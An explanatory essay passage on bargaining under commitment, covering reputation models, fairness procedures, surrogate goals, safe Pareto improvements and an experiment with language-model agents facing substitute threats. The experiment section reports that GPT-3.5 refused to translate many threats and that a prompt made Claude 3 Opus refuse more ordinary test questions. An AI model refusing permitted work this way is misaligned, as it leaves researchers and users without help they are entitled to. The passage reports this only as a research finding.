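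Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units, and a party that concedes loses one unit for every unit of overlap between their demands. If both ask for 60, the overlap is 20. A party that concedes gets 40, loses 20 and keeps 20, which is more than the zero it would get if neither conceded. If both ask for 80, the overlap is 60. A party that concedes gets 20, loses 60 and ends up at minus 40, so neither backs down. By asking for 80, each party has in effect helped to bind the other to the other's demand, because it increased the penalty for conceding.

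One of Dutta's examples comes from talks between Canada and the United States in the 1980s over the waters of the Canadian Arctic. After Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters, Canadian voters saw the issue as a challenge to the nation, which left the government little room to compromise. The negotiators had more room in a later round, when they sidestepped the question of sovereignty.

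### Waiting to see who is obstinate

If the parties can still give in after their demands clash, each may wait for the other to do so. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul suppose that a bargainer has a small chance of being obstinate, always demanding the same share and never accepting less. An ordinary bargainer can imitate an obstinate one. Bargainers are uncertain about what Abreu and Gul call the opponent's "strategic posture", whereas most earlier work on bargaining with hidden information dealt with uncertainty about costs or values.

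Suppose both parties demand 60, and each discounts the future at 10% a year. A party that gives in now gets 40, so waiting costs it about 4 units a year. If the other gives in first, it gains 20. For each to be willing to go on waiting, the other must be giving in at a rate of

4 / 20 = 0.2 per year.

With this rate on both sides, one of them typically gives in after about two and a half years. An ordinary bargainer expects to do no better than by conceding at once, so the delay on average uses up the 20 units in dispute.

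Small differences in reputation can greatly change the outcome. If each party has a 1% chance of being obstinate, neither gives in immediately, and the wait can last up to 23 years. If one party's chance is 10% and the other's is still 1%, the party with the 1% chance gives in at the start with probability 0.9. Abreu and Gul show that if bargainers can choose from a wide range of obstinate demands to imitate, delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very rare. The more patient party then gets the larger share.

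Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that people did imitate obstinate bargainers. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model commitments that can wear off. The parties first commit to incompatible offers and agree once one commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

All this depends on at least one side being able to retreat. If each side has a 1% chance of being obstinate, both are obstinate in only one pair in ten thousand, and only those pairs never agree. If both sides have bound themselves irrevocably, no pair with incompatible demands ever agrees, however long they wait.

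### Doubts about strength and doubts about strategy

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, writes that later work has emphasised two answers, private information and commitment problems.

Private information can prevent a settlement. Suppose state A has a 70% chance of winning a war over 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80. But if B thinks A's chance is only 40%, B expects to get 50 from a war and won't accept a settlement that gives A more than 50, so A does better to fight.

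Reliable evidence of A's strength would remove this obstacle. DiGiovanni gives the example of a "mock fight" deal, in which the sides divide the prize according to their chances of winning, here 70 to 30. But neither side would learn from the evidence what the other will demand. Even if both know that A's chance of winning is 70%, A could commit to getting at least 78 and B to giving up no more than 62. They would then go to war even though neither had misjudged the other's strength, costs or values.

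In the literature on war, a "commitment problem" usually means that a state can't bind itself to honour an agreement later, perhaps because its power is growing. In this example, the problem arises because both states could bind themselves and did so too soon. Better ways of enforcing promises would help with the usual commitment problem, but could worsen this one by making blind commitments easier.

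### Demanding a fair share

Yudkowsky and Samin advise demanding a fair share and accepting unfair demands just rarely enough that the other side would expect more from a fair demand. A bargainer who considers 50 fair and can still respond to a demand of 60 would accept it slightly less than five times in six, say 82% of the time.

She accepts a demand for 60 too often if her counterpart can't distinguish her from people who always accept. Once those people make up more than about 7% of the bargainers he might meet, asking for 60 earns him more than 50 on average. The other bargainers can offset this by rejecting the demand more often, up to a point.

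| Share of bargainers who always accept 60 | The others must accept less often than |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |

If more than five in six always accept, asking for 60 pays even if everyone else always refuses.

### Settling for less than either thinks fair

Two honest parties with different ideas of fairness also lose everything whenever a demand is rejected. Yudkowsky proposed a less wasteful method in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, the first party thinks it would be fair for each to get 12, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. If they fail to agree, each gets 8. The first party shouldn't accept the second's split, because that would reward others for adopting self-serving standards. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the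 second party. The second party then gets less than the 12 an equal split would have given it, and both still do better than 8.

To find a compromise, each party prepares a series of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both parties and more unfair to the one that prepared the series. In Yudkowsky's example, a party starts with 100 each, then lists 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The parties settle on an outcome that both series allow.

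Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing the 100 units, and Alice thinks 50 each is fair. At each step she offers to give up 3 units if Bob gives up 1. Bob thinks he deserves 60, and at each step he offers to give up 3 if Alice gives up 1. After five steps, both series of offers reach 35 for Alice and 45 for Bob. The next table shows what happens if Bob makes other claims.

| Bob's idea of his fair share | Alice gets | Bob gets |
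|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 35 | 45 |
| 70 | 20 | 40 |

Bob gets 5 units less for every 10 he adds to his claim, so he has no reason to exaggerate. If he sincerely thinks 60 is fair, they still save 80 of the 100 units. Neither party has to see the other's series in advance, so the method suits people who must commit without that information.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested wasting even less by giving each party what the other thinks it deserves, so Alice would get 40 and Bob 50. But Bob would then get 50 whatever he claimed, so claiming more would reduce Alice's share but not his own. Another commenter pointed out that even a slightly spiteful Bob would do this. Yudkowsky also wanted the penalty to be steep enough that a few bargainers who accept skewed terms wouldn't tempt everyone else to skew their claims.

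The penalty must account for Bob's other opportunities. In Yudkowsky's example, a buyer gets half as many paperclips as he wanted, at a lower and less fair price. If he can get the same offer next door, he ends up with all his paperclips for less money and so gains from his unfair demand.

DiGiovanni's main objection is that a party may refuse to take part in the procedure. He imagines two AIs, Friendly, which shares human aims, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will give in, and wouldn't much mind a conflict anyway. Clippy refuses the procedure because agreeing to it would give Friendly less to fear from a conflict, and Friendly might then demand more.

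Suppose Clippy plans to demand 80 of the 100 units and thinks Friendly has a 90% chance of conceding. If a conflict is worth nothing to Clippy, it expects to get 72 units on average by making the demand. If it expects Friendly to hold out for an even split under the procedure, taking part is worth at most 50. Clippy would therefore decline to take part if it thought the chance of concession was above 62.5%. The procedure removes Clippy's incentive to exaggerate only after it has agreed to take part.

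Friendly could respond by committing to demand no more if Clippy joins than it would have demanded otherwise. If Friendly would have conceded, Clippy still gets 80. If Friendly would have insisted on half, their series meet at 5 for Friendly and 35 for Clippy. Clippy now expects 75.5, so joining is better than staying out. But before Clippy decides, Friendly has to convince it of what Friendly would have done in a situation that will never arise. DiGiovanni thinks this may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment. He also suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident of a concession, though he says this needs a separate argument.

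### How much to demand, when to wait and what to reveal

A bargainer who can't tell whether the wary or the confident belief is right has little reason to ask for 60 rather than 50. If she gives each belief equal weight, asking for 60 is worth 46.5 and asking for 50 is worth 46.25. The higher demand gains her a quarter of a unit on average but raises the chance of failure from 7.5% to 22.5%.

The case for moderation is stronger if failure is worse than getting nothing. A confident bargainer should ask for 60 only if she would lose less than 35 units from a failure. If she would lose between 35 and 150, she should ask for 50, and if she would lose more, she should ask for 40. But a counterpart who knows that she fears failure this much may demand 60, so she has a reason to hide that fear.

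She should also consider how many others reason as she does. Suppose that, with probability c, her counterpart will demand whatever she demands, and that her confident belief applies the rest of the time. Asking for 60 is then worth 51(1 − c), and asking for 50 is worth 50c + 47.5(1 − c). The lower demand is better once c exceeds about 6.5%. An evidential or functional decision theorist would accept this calculation. A causal decision theorist who expects people like her to ask for 60 would reject it, because against them she gets nothing whether she asks for 50 or 60.

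Waiting to see the counterpart's demand is attractive if it doesn't change that demand, because the bargainer can then take whatever is left. The wary bargainer would average 56 instead of 45, and the confident one 58 instead of 51. If the counterpart would demand more from someone who looks first, waiting is still better as long as his average demand rises by less than 11 for the wary bargainer or 7 for the confident one. Waiting is safest when the counterpart has already fixed his demand and can't have made it depend on whether the bargainer looked.

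If he hasn't yet committed and can verify her policy, she does better to reveal it. Once he sees that she is committed to demanding 50, his best reply is to demand 50 too. She could publish a demand of 60 instead, but this is better for her only if the chance that he gives in is more than five in six. If her policy is to take whatever he leaves, publishing it gives him a reason to demand nearly everything.

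Revealing the facts behind a demand can have a different effect from revealing the demand itself. In Roth's experiments, when only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually kept the larger prize secret. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for half the tickets, the only standard both players could apply with the information they shared.

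## Making carried-out threats less harmful

Even if no policy of refusal can deter every threatener, a target can try to reduce the harm she suffers when deterrence fails. In the base game, she loses 10 when she refuses a threat. Several researchers have looked for ways to remove that loss without changing the threatener's incentives.

### A harmless thing to threaten

Caspar Oesterheld proposed one method in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

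A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a target adopts, or gives to an agent that responds to threats on the target's behalf. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to make the agent give in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

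In the base game, the target's agent would treat some harmless act as a loss of 10, and the act would reduce the threatener's payoff by 2.

| What happens | Threatener | Target, as her agent sees it | Target, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| The agent refuses, and the threatener carries out the real threat | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| The agent refuses, and the threatener carries out the substitute threat | −2 | −10 | 0 |

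Suppose the agent gives in to half of all threats. The threatener expects to gain 1 from either kind of threat, so he has the same reason to threaten as before. The target's average loss per threat falls from 7 to 2. She still loses 4 whenever her agent gives in, so a surrogate goal doesn't protect her from threats that succeed. It also doesn't help against someone who benefits from the harm itself, such as a ransomware gang that can sell the stolen files.

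### An equal response that the threatener believes

The agent must respond to the substitute threat just as it responds to the real one. If it gives in to half of all real threats but only 40% of substitute ones, the threatener expects a payoff of 1 from a real threat and 0.4 from a substitute, so he makes the real one. If it instead gives in to 60% of substitute threats, he expects 1.6 from a substitute, and people who would otherwise have left the target alone may start to threaten her.

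If the agent responds to threats against the surrogate goal exactly as it does to threats against the original goal, the threatener has no reason to prefer targeting the surrogate. DiGiovanni, in a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, therefore has the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another option, making the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. This has the drawback of also changing how the agent behaves towards a threatener who has overlooked the surrogate goal.

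The threatener also has to believe that the surrogate goal is genuine. Suppose he sees a 10% chance that it is fake, in which case the agent would never give in to a substitute threat. He then expects the agent to give in 45% of the time instead of 50%, and prefers the substitute only if he would lose less than about 1.45 by carrying it out. If he sees a 20% chance of a fake, that loss has to be less than 1, and at 50% the substitute is no better than the real threat even if he would lose nothing. A target can compensate him by choosing a substitute that reduces this loss, as the agenda allows. But a smaller loss also makes threats worthwhile when the agent is less likely to give in. With a loss of 1, a threatener who trusts the surrogate goal needs to think the agent more than one-fifth likely to give in, whereas the threshold for a real threat is one third.

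Baumann's original proposal, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk), warns that if the target only pretends to have a new goal, the threatener might see through this and threaten what she really cares about. The threatener might do the same if her new goal is genuine but he thinks she is pretending. Baumann thinks this would leave her no worse off than having no surrogate goal, because she still cares about her original goal and would respond as she would have anyway.

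The two sides may also not know whether the threatener would lose more by carrying out the original threat or the substitute. Baumann lists this as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who knows what he would lose by carrying out each threat, but the target doesn't. The threatener uses the substitute if he would lose less by carrying it out, but the smaller loss also strengthens his bargaining position. Under Nash's solution, he can raise his demand by half the reduction in his loss. In the base game, reducing his loss from 2 to 1 would raise the demand from 4 to 4.5.

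The next table applies the model to the base game. It assumes that the threatener would carry out one threat in five and that his costs for the two threats vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average amount the substitute saves the threatener | Chance that he uses it | Harm the target avoids | Extra she concedes | Her net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
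| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The target does best with a substitute that is somewhat easier for the threatener, though he will then still sometimes make the real threat. If he would carry out only one threat in fifty, she avoids a tenth as much harm and loses overall in every row.

Even if a threatener knows how much the original goal matters to the target, he may be unsure how much the surrogate goal does. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener who does very badly if the target turns out to be almost impossible to pressure. If one standard deviation of error in his estimate for the surrogate goal is a factor of 2.7, he will threaten that goal only if it seems about 1.6 times as vulnerable as the original. If it is a factor of 7.4, the surrogate goal must seem more than seven times as vulnerable,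 and an agent that cared that much about it would give in far too easily. Baumann adds that real threateners may be less averse to uncertainty.

### Safe Pareto improvements

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals to what they called safe Pareto improvements. They considered people who send representatives to play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. These people can look for new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. The improvement is "safe" because it doesn't depend on predicting the representatives' play.

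Another example in the agenda is a simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, state A was 70% likely to win a war, and the two states had committed to incompatible demands. A real war would leave A with 60 units and the other state with 20 on average. A simulated war in which the winner takes everything would leave them with 70 and 30 on average. The states don't have to agree on a fair split first, and neither has to lower its demand. The Center sees a historical precedent in single combat, though with important differences.

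### A program that renegotiates

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) applied the idea to programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two people have their AI assistants choose a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person thinks the other's assistant will probably yield to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always demands its owner's favourite slot, and both get 0.

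A renegotiation program keeps such a program as its default and adds a fallback. It works as follows.

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. Here they would insist on slots 1 and 2.
3. It looks up the outcome that its owner would accept instead, which must be at least as good for both people. Here that is slot 3.
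4. If the other program has the same replacement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise both stick to their defaults.

Both people now get 1. Neither program has softened its demand, and a program without a fallback still faces the original default.

A party might still refuse to use such a program. Suppose the first person thinks the other assistant has an 80% chance of yielding to her. Insisting on slot 1 is then worth 2.4 to her, and a fallback to slot 3 after every clash raises this to 2.6. But the other side may see her fallback and bargain harder. If the chance that it yields drops below 70%, she would have done better without the fallback. If the people who bargain harder also refuse to renegotiate, the fallback never helps her against them, and any drop below 80% leaves her worse off.

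DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming each party is certain that, if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other program will treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default. They find it implausible that anyone would punish a program for a fallback that makes no difference to how it treats them. Under this assumption, using a renegotiation program never lowers a party's expected payoff, however wrong her other beliefs are.

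The parties also have to agree on the replacement. If one program will replace a clash only with slot 1 and the other only with slot 2, the original dispute recurs. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes. This set may depend on the other program. The programs then choose a replacement that is in both sets.

An agreement is efficient if no alternative would benefit one party without hurting another. A party can safely add outcomes to her set if they give the other party no more than the efficient agreement that is worst for him, or no more than he would have got anyway, because he can't gain from such an offer by bargaining harder. If both parties add outcomes of this kind, each is sure to get at least what the efficient agreement that is worst for it would give, so neither does worse than if it had conceded everything at the start. In the meeting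 example, each gets at least 1. In the base game, the threatener would get at least 0 and the target would lose at most 4, even after the target had refused a threat.

This guarantee also assumes that each party is certain the other will respond to the added outcomes, if at all, only by accepting some of them, and that each party includes such outcomes when doing so doesn't make her worse off. It doesn't require the parties to have predicted each other's demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the parties may end up with no more than the guaranteed minimum.

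The Center's agenda lists several unresolved problems. The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, and its extension to cases where one party moves first still needs checking. A party that fears exploitation may check only whether another program renegotiates, without studying it further, and then bargain harder if it does. The published program also offers its fallback too freely, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The Center thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't confirmed it.

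### Bolder demands once conflict is cheaper

The guarantee holds for any given pair of demands, but people may choose different demands once they know about it. Suppose two of the confident bargainers who were dividing 100 units would each lose 100 if they failed to agree. Each does best to ask for 50, so each gets 50. If they know that failure will instead leave them with nothing, each does best to ask for 60, so they fail to agree and both get nothing. That is better than losing 100, but each is 50 worse off than without the guarantee.

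The Center has two working definitions of what avoiding this would require. A party satisfies *participation independence* if her demands are the same as if her counterpart had not taken part in the improvement. She satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if her demands are the same as if she had known beforehand that he would not take part. The confident bargainer commits before she can see whether he is taking part, so she asks for 60 either way and satisfies the first condition. She violates the second, because she would have asked for 50 if she had known there would be no guarantee.

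In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each party to prefer taking part. The Center is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. A party that satisfies foreknowledge independence at least makes no bolder demands on people who turn out not to take part.

Vojtech Kovarik's main objection to surrogate goals was a similar problem. In his example, bandits stop the caravan of a merchant who has committed to treating toy guns like real ones. The merchant's payoffs are as follows.

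| | Bandits carry toy guns | Bandits carry real guns |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan resists | 9 | −2 |
| Caravan gives in | 4 | 3 |

If a share u of the bandits carry toy guns, resisting is worth 11u − 2 to the merchant and giving in is worth u + 3. Once more than half of the bandits have switched to toy guns, the merchant does best to order every caravan to resist. Bandits who can visibly commit beforehand therefore do better to keep their real guns, because caravans will then give in. Resisting may spread without any planning if merchants whose caravans resist earn more.

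One reader answered that the caravan should also commit to resisting only as often as it would if toy guns didn't exist. Kovarik agreed that this would work but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment, since a world without toy guns might differ in many other ways. He thought some advanced AI systems might be able to make it.

Oesterheld said he already knew about the difficulty and didn't think it was so hard to overcome. Suppose two people send lawyers to negotiate and sign contracts that pay the lawyers as if harmless losses were real losses. A client may beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring her. Oesterheld admitted that clients might start hiring more aggressive lawyers.

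The order of commitments matters for the same reason. If a target's agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how stubborn to be, it decides as if it could really lose 10. If the target sets the agent's policy first, knowing that the agent will get a surrogate goal later, she compares a loss of 4 from giving in with no loss from refusing. She will be tempted to have the agent refuse every demand, and a threatener who realises this has no reason to use the substitute.

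Oesterheld also pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. A surrogate goal may improve on the target's default policy without being better than every other policy. If her agent gives in half the time, a surrogate goal reduces her loss from 7 per threat to 2. But if threateners would learn of a policy of refusal before committing, she could adopt that policy instead and lose nothing. One answer he discusses is to treat these as separate decisions, with the target adopting the surrogate goal first and only then considering whether to refuse. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by showing that a party can improve on any program she would otherwise have chosen, including one that always refuses.

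### Promises an outsider can check

A threatener can trust a surrogate goal only if he can see how the target's agent makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) instead study improvements that rely on promises about visible actions, which a court could enforce. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or sending its navy. The first country's payoff is listed first.

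| | Second country announces | Second country sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| First country announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| First country sends its navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If each country expects to get 5, no single settlement will satisfy both. But they can write their choices on slips of paper, reveal them together, and carry out a replacement that they agreed on beforehand for each combination. Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so 5 stays at 5, 2 becomes 3.2 and 0 becomes 2. By this formula, a clash costs each country 4 instead of 10. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print a loss of 5.5, which doesn't fit their formula, but the countries can get a loss of 4 by tossing a coin between war and a joint announcement.)

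The other gains come from claiming the whole seaway, including the other country's established waters, which neither country would normally do. If both claim all of it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other loses 1, so they can mix such outcomes to produce the payoffs they need. The new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the countries will make the same choices in it.

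*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) later added options for the parties to promise to destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result. In randomly generated games, these options made improvements substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods did, and payments between the parties helped most.

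Destroying winnings can't produce an improvement of this kind in the base game. When the threatener makes no threat, or makes one and gets paid, neither party can gain without the other losing, so the target's payoffs of 0 and −4 must stay the same. If a formula that multiplies every payoff by one number and adds another leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged, so her loss of 10 stays too.

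A contract with an outsider could still help, because such contracts work in almost any game where the players' combined payoff varies. In the base game, that payoff falls from 0 to −12 when the threatener carries out a refused threat. Another option, from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, requires that both parties can credibly reveal what they would have done. They can then promise to replace any inefficient result with a better one. But a threatener who has already bound himself to the real threat can't make either agreement.

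### Substitute threats against language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models can treat real and substitute threats alike. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly substitute threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an entry in the company's directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. They compared how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the substitute threat with how often the original model gave in to the real one, normally using 20 answers per scenario.

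They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on examples of the right response. The third used three separate queries, in which the model detected a substitute threat, translated it into the corresponding real one, and answered the translation. The fourth was the same but used a model fine-tuned to translate. With separate queries, the model doesn't know that the threat is harmless when it decides whether to give in. If it knew, it might refuse more often, like the merchant's caravans.

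Fine-tuning came closest to making the two responses equal, the three-query method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested, though GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 scenarios produced usable answers with the three-query method.

The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat. The three-query method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuned models changed by about 9%. The simple prompt changed behaviour by a little over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10% if it didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on general ability tests, apparently mostly because it refused more questions.

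The researchers used old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) and did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before they published. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so the researchers had to write instructions to correct this. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better. The experiment also didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal.

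The Center plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests and what would count as a clear failure. In the Center's agenda, its researchers report anecdotal evidence that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with a lot of background material.

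### What the parties still have to believe

A surrogate goal depends less on the threatener's prior than a policy of refusal does. A refusal policy deters him only if he thinks the target is at least two-thirds likely to refuse. He will switch to a substitute threat as long as he knows about the surrogate goal and trusts that it is genuine. If he commits to a real threat before learning of the surrogate goal, the target is no worse off than she would be without the goal.

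Suppose again that her agent gives in half the time. If 30% of threateners commit without knowing about the surrogate goal, her average loss per threat is

0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.5,

which is half of what it would be without one. Even if 90% don't know, her loss is 6.5 instead of 7. With a policy of refusal, by contrast, she did worse than by giving in once more than 40% of threateners committed blind. But her advantage is then small enough that an 8% rise in the number of threats would cancel it, so she still has to judge whether the surrogate goal will attract more of them.

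Renegotiation depends more heavily on prior beliefs, because a party has to predict how people who don't take part will treat her. In the meeting example, suppose that people who also renegotiate would still yield to the first person 80% of the time, while those who decline would yield only 70% of the time if she has a fallback. If a share r of people renegotiate, using the fallback is worth

2.6r + 2.1(1 − r),

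which is more than the 2.4 she gets without it only if r is above 60%. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this calculation by assuming she is certain that nobody will treat her worse. Without that certainty, she faces the same kind of problem as the threatener in the base game, and as Clippy when it declined to join Yudkowsky's procedure. She has to estimate what share of strangers will respond well to her program, and she has to do it before she can read theirs.
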